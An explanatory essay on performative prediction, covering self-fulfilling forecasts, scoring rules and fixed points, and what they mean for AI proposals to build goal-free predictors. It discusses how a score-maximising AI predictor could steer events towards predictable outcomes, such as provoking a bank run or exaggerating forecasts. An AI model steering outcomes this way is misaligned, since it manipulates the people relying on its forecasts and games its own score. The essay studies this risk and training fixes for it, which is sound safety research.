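# Predictors whose forecasts change what they predict

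## Forecasts that leave their target alone and forecasts that change it

A *performative forecast* changes the probability of the outcome it describes, as a published warning about a bank, an opinion poll or a prominent share tip may do. Forecasters usually assume that their forecasts have no such effect. Sociologists and economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether anyone can correctly predict such outcomes in public. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction. It now also matters to a proposal in AI safety to build very capable systems that predict the world without pursuing aims in it.

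The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, contrasted predictions about a comet with a rumour about a bank. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Merton's fictional bank, the Last National, is flourishing in 1932, with a large part of its resources in liquid form, when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Without the rumour, the bank would have lasted for years. But enough depositors believe it and try to withdraw their money that the bank fails, because no bank can pay everyone at once.

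Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a footnote he called the opposite case, in which announcing a prediction changes behaviour so that the prediction fails, a "suicidal prophecy"; most writers now call it self-defeating. Others kept rediscovering the idea, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity" among its later names. Merton also saw why self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to catch. If a rumour causes a bank to fail, whoever started it can cite the failure as proof that they were right.

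### Predictors that pursue nothing

Forecasts that leave their target alone, such as forecasts of a comet, have recently been used in an argument about AI. Many AI researchers worry that a system able to predict the world very well would develop goals of its own, and that those goals might not be ours. One reply is that existing predictors work without goals. An astronomical table gives the minute of an eclipse decades ahead, and a weather model computes next week's rain from the measured state of the atmosphere and the equations of physics. No part of either calculation ranks one outcome above another, and the results don't depend on what anyone wants. Both predict well without pursuing anything, so prediction does not require goals. An *existence-proof predictor* is a working system cited to make this point, one that predicts well and plainly pursues nothing.

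*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero, comes closest to a formal statement that prediction is possible without preference. It argues from the laws of physics, which yield a system's future state from its present one. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree, and a simulator built on such laws would predict without preferring any result. The paper defines a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal. By that test a chess engine has a goal, since it favours winning. A classifier that simply learns to assign high probability to whatever the data contains has none, though it would have a preference if engineers gave one class double weight in training.

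Two companion papers apply this idea to systems that answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies a question-answering predictor as not goal-directed because it does not act to push its environment towards a preferred state. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from making predictions in order to bring something about. They call a predictor that does only the former "disinterested".

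The argument is sound but modest as an existence proof. A single eclipse table refutes the claim that every good predictor must have goals. But eclipse tables and weather models also cannot affect what they predict, so they provide no evidence about how a predictor would behave if its forecasts could change the outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues concede a version of this point. They write that an estimator that ignores its own influence on events risks systematic error, while one that takes its influence into account may acquire an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers.

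### The missing arrow

The difference is easy to draw.

```
Isolated:      forecast <--- state of the world today ---> outcome

Performative:  forecast <--- state of the world today ---> outcome
                  |                                           ^
                  +-------------------------------------------+
```

In the upper graph, the forecast and the outcome agree because they share a cause. The positions of the Sun and Moon today determine both the number in the table and the later shadow on the ground. *Causal isolation* means that no causal path runs from the forecast to the outcome. The lower graph has such a path, so its forecast is not causally isolated.

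A good way to test whether a forecast changes its target is to imagine a misprint that alters the forecast and nothing else. An eclipse still arrives on time if an almanac prints the wrong minute for it, but a bank's reserves may well change if a newspaper prints the wrong figure for them.

Whether a forecast can change its target depends on the particular forecast and target, not on whether the subject is astronomy, meteorology or economics. A storm forecast cannot move the storm, but it can change the number of people the storm kills, because some people will board up their houses or leave. Similarly, an eclipse forecast cannot delay the eclipse but can increase hotel bookings along its path. How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. Tomorrow's weather does not depend on today's bulletin, but *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) counts climate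 forecasts as performative, since they shape policies that affect later weather.

A forecast can change its target without anyone reading or believing it. It only needs some way to affect the outcome, most commonly through human readers. Merton thought the effect was peculiar to human affairs, but *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) reports a counterexample from the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum. A fire-control system, the machinery that aims a weapon, obeys only natural laws. It computes where a shot will land and uses any predicted miss to correct the aim, so the miss does not happen.

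The point about pairs somewhat weakens the existence-proof argument. An eclipse table answers one sort of question, and none of its answers affect what they predict. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe is meant to assign probabilities to a vast range of statements in ordinary language. Some of those statements will be about comets, which a forecast does not affect, and others will be about banks, which a forecast can affect, so the predictor's answers will not all be isolated from their targets.

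### How an output reaches its target

The simplest way a forecast can change its target is through people acting on it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation service after a big concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, so the service reasonably predicts that a small country road will be fastest. Everyone then takes that road, and it jams.

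A forecast kept from the public, and even from the person it concerns, can still change what it predicts if an institution acts on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that when a bank scores applicants for their risk of default, those with bad scores may have to pay higher interest, which makes default more likely, so the model ends up underestimating the risk. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra money on them, hoping to prove the forecasts wrong. A central bank's staff forecast inflation, and the bank uses the forecast in setting the interest rate, which affects inflation.

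The third route is slower and works through training data. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If engineers later train a new version of the model on records of what people watched, some of what it learns about their taste will reflect the old version's choices. This route matters for the question of goals in a way the other two do not, because it lets a predictor's influence on the world shape the predictor itself.

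### Response functions, with an election

If p is a released forecast, the *response function* f gives the true probability of the outcome after the release, f(p). The slope of f is the *feedback strength*, which measures how much the true probability changes when the forecast changes. Under causal isolation, f(p) is the same for every p, so the feedback strength is zero. A *fixed point* is a forecast with f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after it has had its effect.

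An election makes this concrete. (The forecast here is a share of the vote instead of a probability, but f does the same job.) Suppose a candidate will get 52% if nobody publishes a poll, and suppose voters like a winner, slightly. With a published forecast P the share becomes

0.52 + 0.2(P − 0.5).

With a feedback strength of 0.2, each point the published forecast is above 50% adds 0.2 points to the candidate's vote. If a pollster correctly finds that the candidate would get 52% without a published forecast, publishing that figure makes it wrong, because it adds 0.4 points and the candidate gets 52.4%. An accurate published forecast P must satisfy P = 0.52 + 0.2(P − 0.5), which gives 0.8P = 0.42 and P = 52.5%.

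If voters sympathise with the underdog, so that the slope is −0.2, publishing a forecast of 52% leads to a result of 51.6%. The forecast that would match the result even after being published is about 51.7%.

| Published forecast | Result if voters follow the leader (slope 0.2) | Result if voters back the underdog (slope −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 51.7% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| 52.0% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
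| 52.5% | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| 60.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes itself true, and a *self-defeating forecast* makes itself false. These categories do not correspond exactly to upward and downward slopes. In the first version of the example, where voters follow the polls, a forecast of 52.5% is self-fulfilling because it would be wrong if kept private but is right when published. The honest private figure of 52% is self-defeating in both versions, because publishing it makes it wrong. A forecast can also make itself true about who wins while being wrong about the vote share. With the slope at 0.2, publishing a forecast of 39% would make the candidate lose with 49.8% of the vote, so the forecast would be right about the loss but off by nearly eleven points.

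The slope alone does not determine whether a forecaster's private estimate stays accurate once it is published. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models self-fulfilling forecasts with the rule f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where q is the probability before any forecast is published and α, between 0 and 1, is the feedback strength. This is a straight line, like the election rule, but f(q) = q, so a forecaster who reports the private estimate is still right afterwards, however strong the feedback. The forecast pulls the outcome towards itself, so a forecast equal to q does not change it. In the election example, voters react to a candidate's lead over 50%, so even an accurate forecast of a lead changes the result, which is why the pollster who reported 52% was wrong.

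The strength of the feedback can also depend on the forecast. In the same paper's second model, extreme forecasts push the outcome back towards an even chance, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The model is f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)q, with w = 4(p − 0.5)². If the candidate's chance is 90% before anyone publishes a forecast, publishing 90% lowers it to about 64%. A forecast of about 78% would still be accurate after publication. Publishing 50% has no effect, because w is then zero.

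### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters need some way of marking their work, and for probabilities the usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*: a way of scoring under which honest reporting earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The quadratic score is the standard example. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and charge the forecaster a penalty of (y − p)². If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

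q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) measures the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot change. The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error and is zero only when p = q, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. For an event with a 70% chance, reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and reporting 90% raises it to 0.25.

The proviso in the definition matters because, once the forecast affects the outcome, f(p) replaces q and the expected penalty becomes f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))². Since p now appears in both terms, a forecaster can reduce the penalty by describing the event accurately and also by making it less uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

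"The best forecast" can therefore mean two things. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it scores best when each forecast's effect on the outcome is counted. It is *performatively stable* if it scores best against the outcome distribution that it produces itself. Under the quadratic score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a forecaster collects there give no reason to change the forecast, even though a better forecast may exist. When feedback strength is zero, as in forecasting comets, the two ideas coincide.

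### The old dispute over public forecasts

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought the feedback made economic forecasting hopeless. In his 1928 habilitation thesis, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he argued that any forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that would change the result and invalidate the forecast. He thought better statistics could not fix this, and that the problem applied to predictions about society in general but not to predictions about nature.

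Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon dealt with election forecasts, including the bandwagon and underdog effects in the example above. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which may. They then asked whether a public prediction could come true despite its influence.

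Both papers answered yes, by the same argument. On a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, the diagonal marks the points where the two agree. The response function starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct after publication. A curve may touch the diagonal more than once, and a curve with a jump may never touch it. The same idea extends to forecasts of several quantities at once through Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

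This refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, provided the response is continuous. Continuity is an idealisation, since a vote share moves in steps of one ballot, but in a large electorate the steps are so small that some forecast will be right to any precision a newspaper would print. A panic that sets in only once a forecast crosses some threshold is a more serious exception.

The argument does not identify which number the forecaster should publish, as Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In Grunberg and Modigliani's market, the price depends on what suppliers expect, and their expectations depend on the published forecast and how far they believe it. Each degree of belief gives a different response function and a different correct forecast. The forecaster must therefore know the whole model, including the forecast's credibility,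 and may never find the correct number even though it exists. Grunberg and Modigliani were more optimistic, concluding that the serious difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera's objection seems right to the extent that the response is hard to measure, but errors in measuring it need not ruin the forecast. A pollster who thinks the bandwagon slope is 0.1 when it is 0.2 will publish about 52.2%, get about 52.4%, and miss by roughly half as much as one who ignores the bandwagon.

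Uncertainty about the response also changes what a forecaster should say. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster whose numbers feed into policy. Under a quadratic penalty, a forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react should correct for the reaction in full, and the forecast is then unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased, because the forecaster is trading bias against variance. A number that provokes a large reaction of unknown size is hard to get right, so the forecaster does better to move away from it.

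Some forecasters can use repeated trials to find a number that remains accurate once published. In the bandwagon election, publishing 52% gives 52.4%, publishing 52.4% in a second poll gives 52.48%, and a third poll brings the result within a hundredth of a point of 52.5%. Each round cuts the gap to a fifth of its size because the feedback slope is 0.2. With a slope steeper than 1, the gap would grow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version in which engineers repeatedly retrain a model on the data that follow each release. The process settles on a stable model if the feedback strength is below a threshold that depends on the scoring function.

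Palacio-Vera's own model also gives reason to doubt how widely the 1954 result applies. He populates a society with "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. With a significant proportion of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it. In a society of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where no correct private one is, because the forecast itself supplies the expectation everybody follows. The main obstacle in that case is credibility rather than knowledge. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public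 prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo's 2025 paper removes the continuity assumption by letting the forecaster randomise among published numbers and by changing what counts as correct. Forecasts must match outcomes on average across a collection of checks chosen beforehand, such as agreement within particular groups of people. This is a form of calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Unlike the fixed-point proofs, the paper gives a method for finding such forecasts, using learning algorithms that work efficiently from observed outcomes, however outcomes respond to the forecasts, as long as they stay within a bounded range.

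He also acknowledges that this kind of correctness guarantees little. All forecasts that pass his checks are performatively stable, but he constructs a case in which the forecasts match the outcomes they produce, pass every check, and explain none of the variation between outcomes. When he scores each rival predictor on the outcomes it would have brought about, the perfectly calibrated one has the largest error.

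## The view that causal isolation keeps accurate predictors from steering

Suppose engineers build a system that always releases the forecast with the best expected accuracy score. When it forecasts an eclipse, it can only try to match the event, because a forecast doesn't affect the Moon's motion. But a forecast of a bank run can affect whether the run happens, so the system can also steer the outcome, and it will do so if it really maximises its score.

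The argument for thinking that causal isolation keeps accurate predictors from steering is that they may never have had an opportunity to steer. A system that would steer at the first opportunity could, until then, have the same record of never steering as an eclipse table.

### The Predict-O-Matic

AI alignment theorist Abram Demski put the argument into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in October 2019. A start-up is building a machine that will answer questions about everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out to the founder that once every household uses the machine, its answers will shape events. If it says that stocks will fall, people will sell. Several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, so something has to determine which one it gives. The founder refuses to build in a preference between futures, because customers would then see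 the machine as a manipulator. He instead chooses the neutral-sounding rule that the machine will give whichever answer has the lowest expected error.

At first the intern finds this reassuring and imagines forecasts of steady share prices and moderate politicians, but then begins to have doubts. Moderate politics may not be the easiest kind to predict. An unpredictable company is easier to forecast once a gloomy forecast has ruined it, and people in a thriving economy have more freedom to do unexpected things. The founder picked the rule because it seemed neutral between possible futures, but it favours predictable ones.

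Later in the story, an economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where people bet on events and gain by bringing about the ones they bet on. A mathematician objects that the learning procedure only adjusts the machine's answers to look more like past observations, which is different from searching for the answer with the best consequences. Demski did not endorse any of his characters' views and said he was unsure how such a machine would behave. So the story does not establish that a trained machine would follow the founder's rule, but it does establish that the rule is not neutral, and that part of the argument can be made exact.

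### What a score rewards

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out what the founder's rule would reward. Their forecaster, a person or a machine, knows the response function f and releases the performatively optimal forecast, the p with the highest expected score S(p, f(p)). They asked whether that forecast is also honest, meaning that it is a fixed point of f.

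Their quadratic score is one minus twice the quadratic penalty, so higher is better. A forecaster who assigns 60% to an event with a fixed 60% chance has an expected score of 0.52.

The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery proved in 2007 that every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex curve G, meaning one that bends upwards like a bowl. G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is p. The slope of this curve is g(p). For the quadratic score,

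G(p) = p² + (1 − p)² and g(p) = 4p − 2.

A forecaster who says p when the true chance is q has the expected score

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

On a graph, this is the height at q of the straight line tangent to the curve at p. Because the curve bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere except at p. Any forecast other than q therefore scores less than G(q) on average, which is why an honest forecast scores best when q is fixed.

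The slope g(p) is also the difference between the forecaster's score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. After a forecast of 60%, the quadratic score is 0.68 if the event happens and 0.28 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.4, which matches 4 × 0.6 − 2. Anyone who has released a forecast above 50% therefore has a stake in the event happening, like someone who has bet on it.

With an event that nobody can influence, the stake is idle. To see what it does otherwise, put f(p) in place of q and differentiate with respect to p. Two of the pieces cancel, leaving

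g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

With more than two outcomes, p, f(p) and g(p) become lists of numbers and the slopes become matrices. The expression becomes Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p), and its two terms have the same roles as in the two-outcome case.

The part containing f(p) − p is the accuracy term. It pulls the forecast towards the truth, because it is positive when the forecast is lower than the truth it produces and negative when the forecast is higher. The other part, f′(p)g(p), is the steering term. It multiplies the feedback strength by the forecaster's stake, so it rewards moving the truth in the direction the forecaster has already bet.

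If f is flat, f′(p) is zero, so the steering term disappears for every forecast and every differentiable proper score. This is the isolation view expressed in calculus. Making f flat changes only the feedback strength, not the forecaster or the scoring rule.

When there is feedback, honest forecasts generally do not maximize the expected score. An honest forecast is a fixed point, f(p) = p, so the accuracy term is zero there. A very small exaggeration therefore barely reduces accuracy, but the steering term is still at full size. Honesty can be optimal only if the steering term is also zero, which under the quadratic score requires either no feedback or a forecast of exactly 50%.

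### An event with a 60% chance

Take the response function

f(p) = p\* + a(p − p\*), with p\* = 0.6.

This is the straight-line rule for self-fulfilling forecasts again, with feedback strength a, so the honest forecast is 60% whatever a is. Setting the sum of the accuracy and steering terms to zero gives the best-scoring forecast,

((1 − a)p\* − a/2) / (1 − 2a),

for a below 0.5, with any answer above 1 cut back to 1.

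| Feedback strength a | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after its release | Expected score | Score of the honest 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.536 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.600 | 0.520 |

At a strength of 0.2, the distortion is under three points, and most users would never notice it. At 0.4, the forecaster does best by saying 80%, which raises the true chance to 68% and leaves the forecast twelve points too high. The event's own uncertainty then contributes 0.2176 to the original penalty, down from 0.24, and the inaccuracy adds 0.0144. The total is 0.232, so the forecaster gets a lower penalty with an inaccurate forecast because the event has become more predictable. From a strength of about 0.44 upwards, the best forecast is 100%.

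In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 post that the paper grew out of, Treutlein and Rubi Hudson compare this to a trader who owns many securities that pay out if an event happens. Buying one more at slightly too high a price can be worth the small loss if it makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the securities the trader already holds. They liken it to a crypto trader who buys their own tokens at inflated prices to create hype.

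The direction of the distortion depends on the event's chance and on the feedback. If an event has a 40% chance, the figures in the table are mirrored and the forecaster understates the chance. If the feedback is negative, so that people work against whatever they read, the best forecast is too cautious. With a = −0.2, the forecaster says 58.6% and the true chance rises slightly to 60.3%, because a less confident forecast now makes the event more certain.

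The size of the error also depends on the score. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, punishes confident mistakes severely. At a = 0.4, the best forecast under this score is about 73%, and the true chance becomes about 65%. The best forecast under the quadratic score is 80%. Treutlein and Hudson found that at a feedback strength of 0.25, logarithmic forecasts can be off by up to about 5 points. The limit for the quadratic score is 12.5 points.

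### Why the pull is towards predictable outcomes

For the quadratic score, the curve G is lowest, at 0.5, when the event has an even chance, and rises to 1 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. An honest forecaster therefore scores better on average when predicting near-certainties than when predicting coin flips. This is harmless as long as the forecaster can't influence which kind of event comes up.

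Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

and it has three fixed points. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% will each be exactly right once depositors have read it. Under the quadratic score, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn 0.82 and the honest forecast of 60% earns 0.52. So far the score looks indifferent between calm and panic.

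But the forecaster can also choose a forecast that isn't a fixed point. Forecasting a run with certainty makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.892. The best forecast on the calm side is about 3%, which leaves the chance of a run at about 8% and scores only 0.844. The performatively optimal forecast is therefore the one that makes a run very likely. It scores best because depositors in this example respond slightly more fully to an extreme warning than to an extreme reassurance, not because the scoring rule favors runs.

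A proper score consistently rewards making an event more predictable only if it treats the two outcomes alike. A proper score with G(p) = p² rewards making the event more likely, and one with G(p) = (1 − p)² rewards making it less likely, even when this makes the event harder to predict. Treutlein and Hudson use these two scores to show that a proper score can favour either outcome.

A natural thought is to look for a score that pays the same for every honest forecast, so that no fixed point is worth more than another. That would require G to be flat. But the bend in G is the very thing that makes a wrong forecast score worse than a right one, and on a flat curve any forecast would do equally well. The incentive to be honest and the incentive to prefer some truths over others come from the same curvature, and no scoring of a single forecaster on a single event can have one without the other.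 (Zero-sum schemes, which score forecasters against each other, try to get round this.)

Decisions based on forecasts can also create an incentive to steer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) contains a case in which the forecast determines which of two situations arises. An event has a 50% chance in one situation and a 25% chance in the other. An honest forecaster ends up in the 50% situation, with an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who says 40% for both ends up in the 25% situation, where the expected penalty is only 0.21, even though the forecast is fifteen percentage points too high, because the event is easier to predict there.

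Forecasts in words have much more room to steer than forecasts of a single number. In *Predictors as Agents*, a blog post, the predictor tells Bob that Alice will support him on a key issue. Bob decides he was wrong about her, makes peace, and gets her support. A different prediction could have led to a different outcome, and the prediction that leads to the simpler story scores best. The post also describes a speech that makes everyone who hears it repeat it and then behave in some extremely predictable way, including killing themselves, though it says such a speech may not exist. I would put little weight on the speech, but a predictor with a huge number of self-consistent answers available does have a lot to choose from.

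### How general the result is

The 60% example uses one score and a straight-line response, but Alan Chan had already shown in 2022, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that the problem is more general for the two kinds of feedback he modelled. If the true probability drifts towards the forecast, no strictly proper score makes the honest forecast optimal, unless the event's probability is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. The same holds if extreme forecasts push the true probability back towards 50%, but there the best forecast is less confident than the truth, because confidence makes the event harder to predict.

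Chan also considered fining forecasters for the gap between what they say and what they believe. If the fine equals the square of the gap, the best forecast in the 60% example at a strength of 0.4 drops from 80% to 63.3%. Larger fines bring it closer to 60% but never all the way. Chan acknowledges that the auditor needs some idea of the honest answer and that nobody knows how to fine an algorithm.

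Oesterheld and colleagues remove the restriction to particular kinds of feedback. They draw the response function at random from a broad family of smooth functions and prove that, with probability one, no fixed point short of certainty is the best-scoring forecast. The accuracy term is zero at a fixed point, so such a point could score best only if the steering term were also zero there, and for a randomly drawn function the probability of that is zero.

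They also limit how bad the distortion can be. Where the best forecast stops short of certainty, the accuracy and steering terms cancel, so in the two-outcome case

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error is the feedback strength times a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. For the quadratic score that ratio is p − 0.5, so the error for the 80% forecast in the table is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which matches the twelve points found there. Weak feedback therefore means small errors, and most forecasts probably have feedback close to zero. This is somewhat reassuring for the proposal to build predictors that answer questions about everything.

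A forecast with a small error can still have a large influence, though. In one constructed example, an event's only fixed point is 80%, and below that its true chance falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast falls. A forecast of 0% then brings the true chance down to 2.4% and scores 0.952, against 0.68 for the honest forecast of 80%. A check of the forecaster's record would show an error of only 2.4 points, even though the forecast made the event nearly 78 points less likely than the honest one would have.

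A scoring rule that makes the ratio g(p)/g′(p) tiny would also reduce the error, and such a rule exists when there are two outcomes. If g(p) grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K for every forecast, so a large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small. Holding the error to one percentage point at a feedback strength of 0.4 requires a K of 40. But then the penalty for a given mistake is nearly 800 times as large when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half, and about 80 trillion times as large at 90% as at 10%. A model trained on such a score would have almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially in this way.

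Under the exponential rule, the score still favours one future over another. Because its G rises all the way from 0 to 1, the rule gives the highest score to the highest fixed point, which in the bank example is the 90% chance of a run. Swapping the outcome labels gives the 10% chance the highest score instead. Whoever designs the score has to decide which outcome it will favour, which the founder in Demski's story refused to do.

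With three or more outcomes, even the impractical repair no longer works. For any given limit on feedback strength, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain level, and when the limit is small, that level shrinks only in proportion to it.

### How large the errors are in a toy model

The same researchers estimated typical errors by simulating forecasts of events with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions, dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to compute, and found the forecast with the best quadratic score for each of the other 948. On average, the forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities it produced and 0.152 from the fixed point. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.100, and moving about eleven gives 0.152.

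Errors varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the forecasts were within 0.042 of the truth, and another quarter were more than 0.138 away. Feedback strength explained only part of this variation, with a correlation of about 0.3. The location of the fixed point mattered more. If the honest answer was close to an even spread over the five outcomes, the forecaster had little incentive to exaggerate.

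How well these figures apply to real forecasts depends on how strong real feedback is, and the simulation assumed that strength rather than measuring it. The line the researchers fitted to their results implies an average feedback strength of about 0.56, measured in the direction in which the truth responds most, which is nearly three times the bandwagon slope in the election example. That value came from the way they drew random matrices, and they present it as a toy setting. The theorems show that distortion is the rule, but they give very little indication of whether it will be large enough to matter for a given share price or election.

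### What the argument assumes

Every result above concerns a forecaster that maximises S(p, f(p)), which builds in two separate assumptions.

One assumption is that the forecaster takes its own effect into account. In most of the paper, f(p) stands for what the forecaster believes will happen if it says p. A system that believed its words had no effect would report its honest beliefs even if the whole stock market was listening, and would often be wrong. A perfectly isolated system that believed it was influential would exaggerate its forecasts, even though this would change nothing. So a score-maximiser stays honest because it believes it is isolated, whether or not it is. A competent system will usually be right about this, since a system that forecasts markets well has good reason to learn how they react to forecasts.

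The other assumption is that the system maximises the score. If it does, the argument is strong, and by the test in *The Scientist AI* such a system has a goal, because it favours predictable outcomes over unpredictable ones when nothing else distinguishes them. But engineers usually train predictors on records of past events, and the training step treats each recorded outcome as fixed. This is called a *stop-gradient*. It leaves the steering term out of the calculation, so the model gets no credit for changing the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this kind of training leads to honest fixed points, even when the forecasts affect the world.

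## The view that the training signal matters, not the isolation

A forecaster may be able to change the event it predicts without having anything to gain by doing so. In the 60% example, at a feedback strength of 0.4, a forecaster scores best by saying 80%. But that better score can shape what a trained forecaster says only if training rewarded its forecast's effect on the event. Without that reward, it could know exactly how its forecast affects the event and still say 60%.

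On this view, the way engineers train a predictor keeps it from steering events. Isolation also prevents steering, because an isolated predictor's forecasts have no effects to reward, but it isn't necessary. Early defenders relied on the predictor not identifying itself in the world it described. Later defenders let it model its influence fully and restrict only what training rewards.

### The dualist predictor

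John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied to Demski's parable within the month. He argued that machine-learning algorithms are in effect Cartesian dualists, who treat themselves as separate from the world they model. An algorithm that receives data about itself looks for patterns in it as in any other data. Its model of the world may include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that makes good forecasts, but nothing in the model identifies that device as the machine itself.

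Maxwell illustrated the difference with a stock analyst who thinks Acme's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, drops it, and looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argued that this check is an extra step that somebody has to build. A machine without it turns data into a forecast, and will sometimes be wrong because of its own influence, like the pollster who publishes 52% and gets 52.4%.

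He offered $100 for the first clear account of how such a machine could go wrong. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models. A model that has to describe itself would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its forecasts and once in its description of the forecasting device. Using one copy for both is simpler, and a model that does so has recognised itself. Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the training algorithm or the model, so there is no second copy to merge. His answer is fair for a model trained on rainfall records but weaker for one trained on text that discusses AI systems at length.

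Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, focused on where the machine's data come from rather than on what it knows. If engineers train it on a fixed list of situations and outcomes, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes used to judge them, and he agreed that it would probably stay dualist. But if they let it forecast real events and score it on what happens next, he argued, models that allow for their own influence will do better, and training will select them. Maxwell said this sounded like reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that succeed, and that he had a different design in mind. Finnveden replied that the engineers might believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

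Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, no longer treats a predictor's ignorance of itself as a safeguard. A predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts if it believes that some forecaster, itself or another machine, is always right. Suppose it drafts many stories about the future and discards the implausible ones. Any story in which the trusted forecaster makes a false announcement looks implausible, so the remaining stories are those in which the announcement causes itself to come true. The predictor then makes a self-fulfilling forecast without knowing that it makes forecasts.

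### Treating the outcome as fixed

A single training step illustrates Treutlein and Hudson's argument about the stop-gradient. Engineers record a forecast p and an outcome y, then calculate how a slightly different p would have changed the penalty (y − p)². With y held fixed, the update moves p towards y.

Averaged over many events, the nudge is proportional to f(p) − p. This is just the accuracy term, so training settles only at an honest fixed point.

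In the 60% example, suppose the feedback strength is 0.4 and the forecaster starts at 80%. The event then happens 68% of the time, so training lowers the forecast. At a forecast of 68% the event happens 63.2% of the time, and at 63.2% it happens 61.3% of the time, so the forecast keeps falling until it reaches 60%. The average score used in training also falls, from 0.536 to 0.520, because each step corrects the forecast's error but leaves out the effect of the new forecast, which makes the event harder to predict.

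With the same events and scoring rule, a different update rule can produce a steering forecast rather than an honest one. Engineers could instead try small random variations of the forecast and keep whichever scored better. They would never need to calculate how p affects y, because the score would already include that effect. Moving from 60% to 61% raises the expected score from 0.520 to about 0.522, so this procedure would raise the forecast to 80%.

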